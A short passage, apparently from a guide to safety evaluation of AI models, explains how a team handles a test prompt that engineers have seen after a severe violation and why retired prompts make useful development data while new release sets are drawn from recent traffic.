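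After a single severe violation, the team may not need to replace its prompts for A and B immediately. If the engineers saw only the prompt that caused it, the team can keep counting that prompt as a violation for A and B, however the repaired model responds. This reduces power very little, because on 3,000 prompts A allows 130 violations and B allows 20. The proof for pass-or-fail reporting doesn't cover this arrangement, but counting the prompt as a violation removes the most direct benefit of having seen it.

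Retired prompts make good development data because they come from real traffic and already have human grades. Engineers can study them, train on them and rerun them on every new version to check that old failures haven't returned. The evaluation group can draw a new release set from recent requests, which also keeps the test close to what users currently ask.
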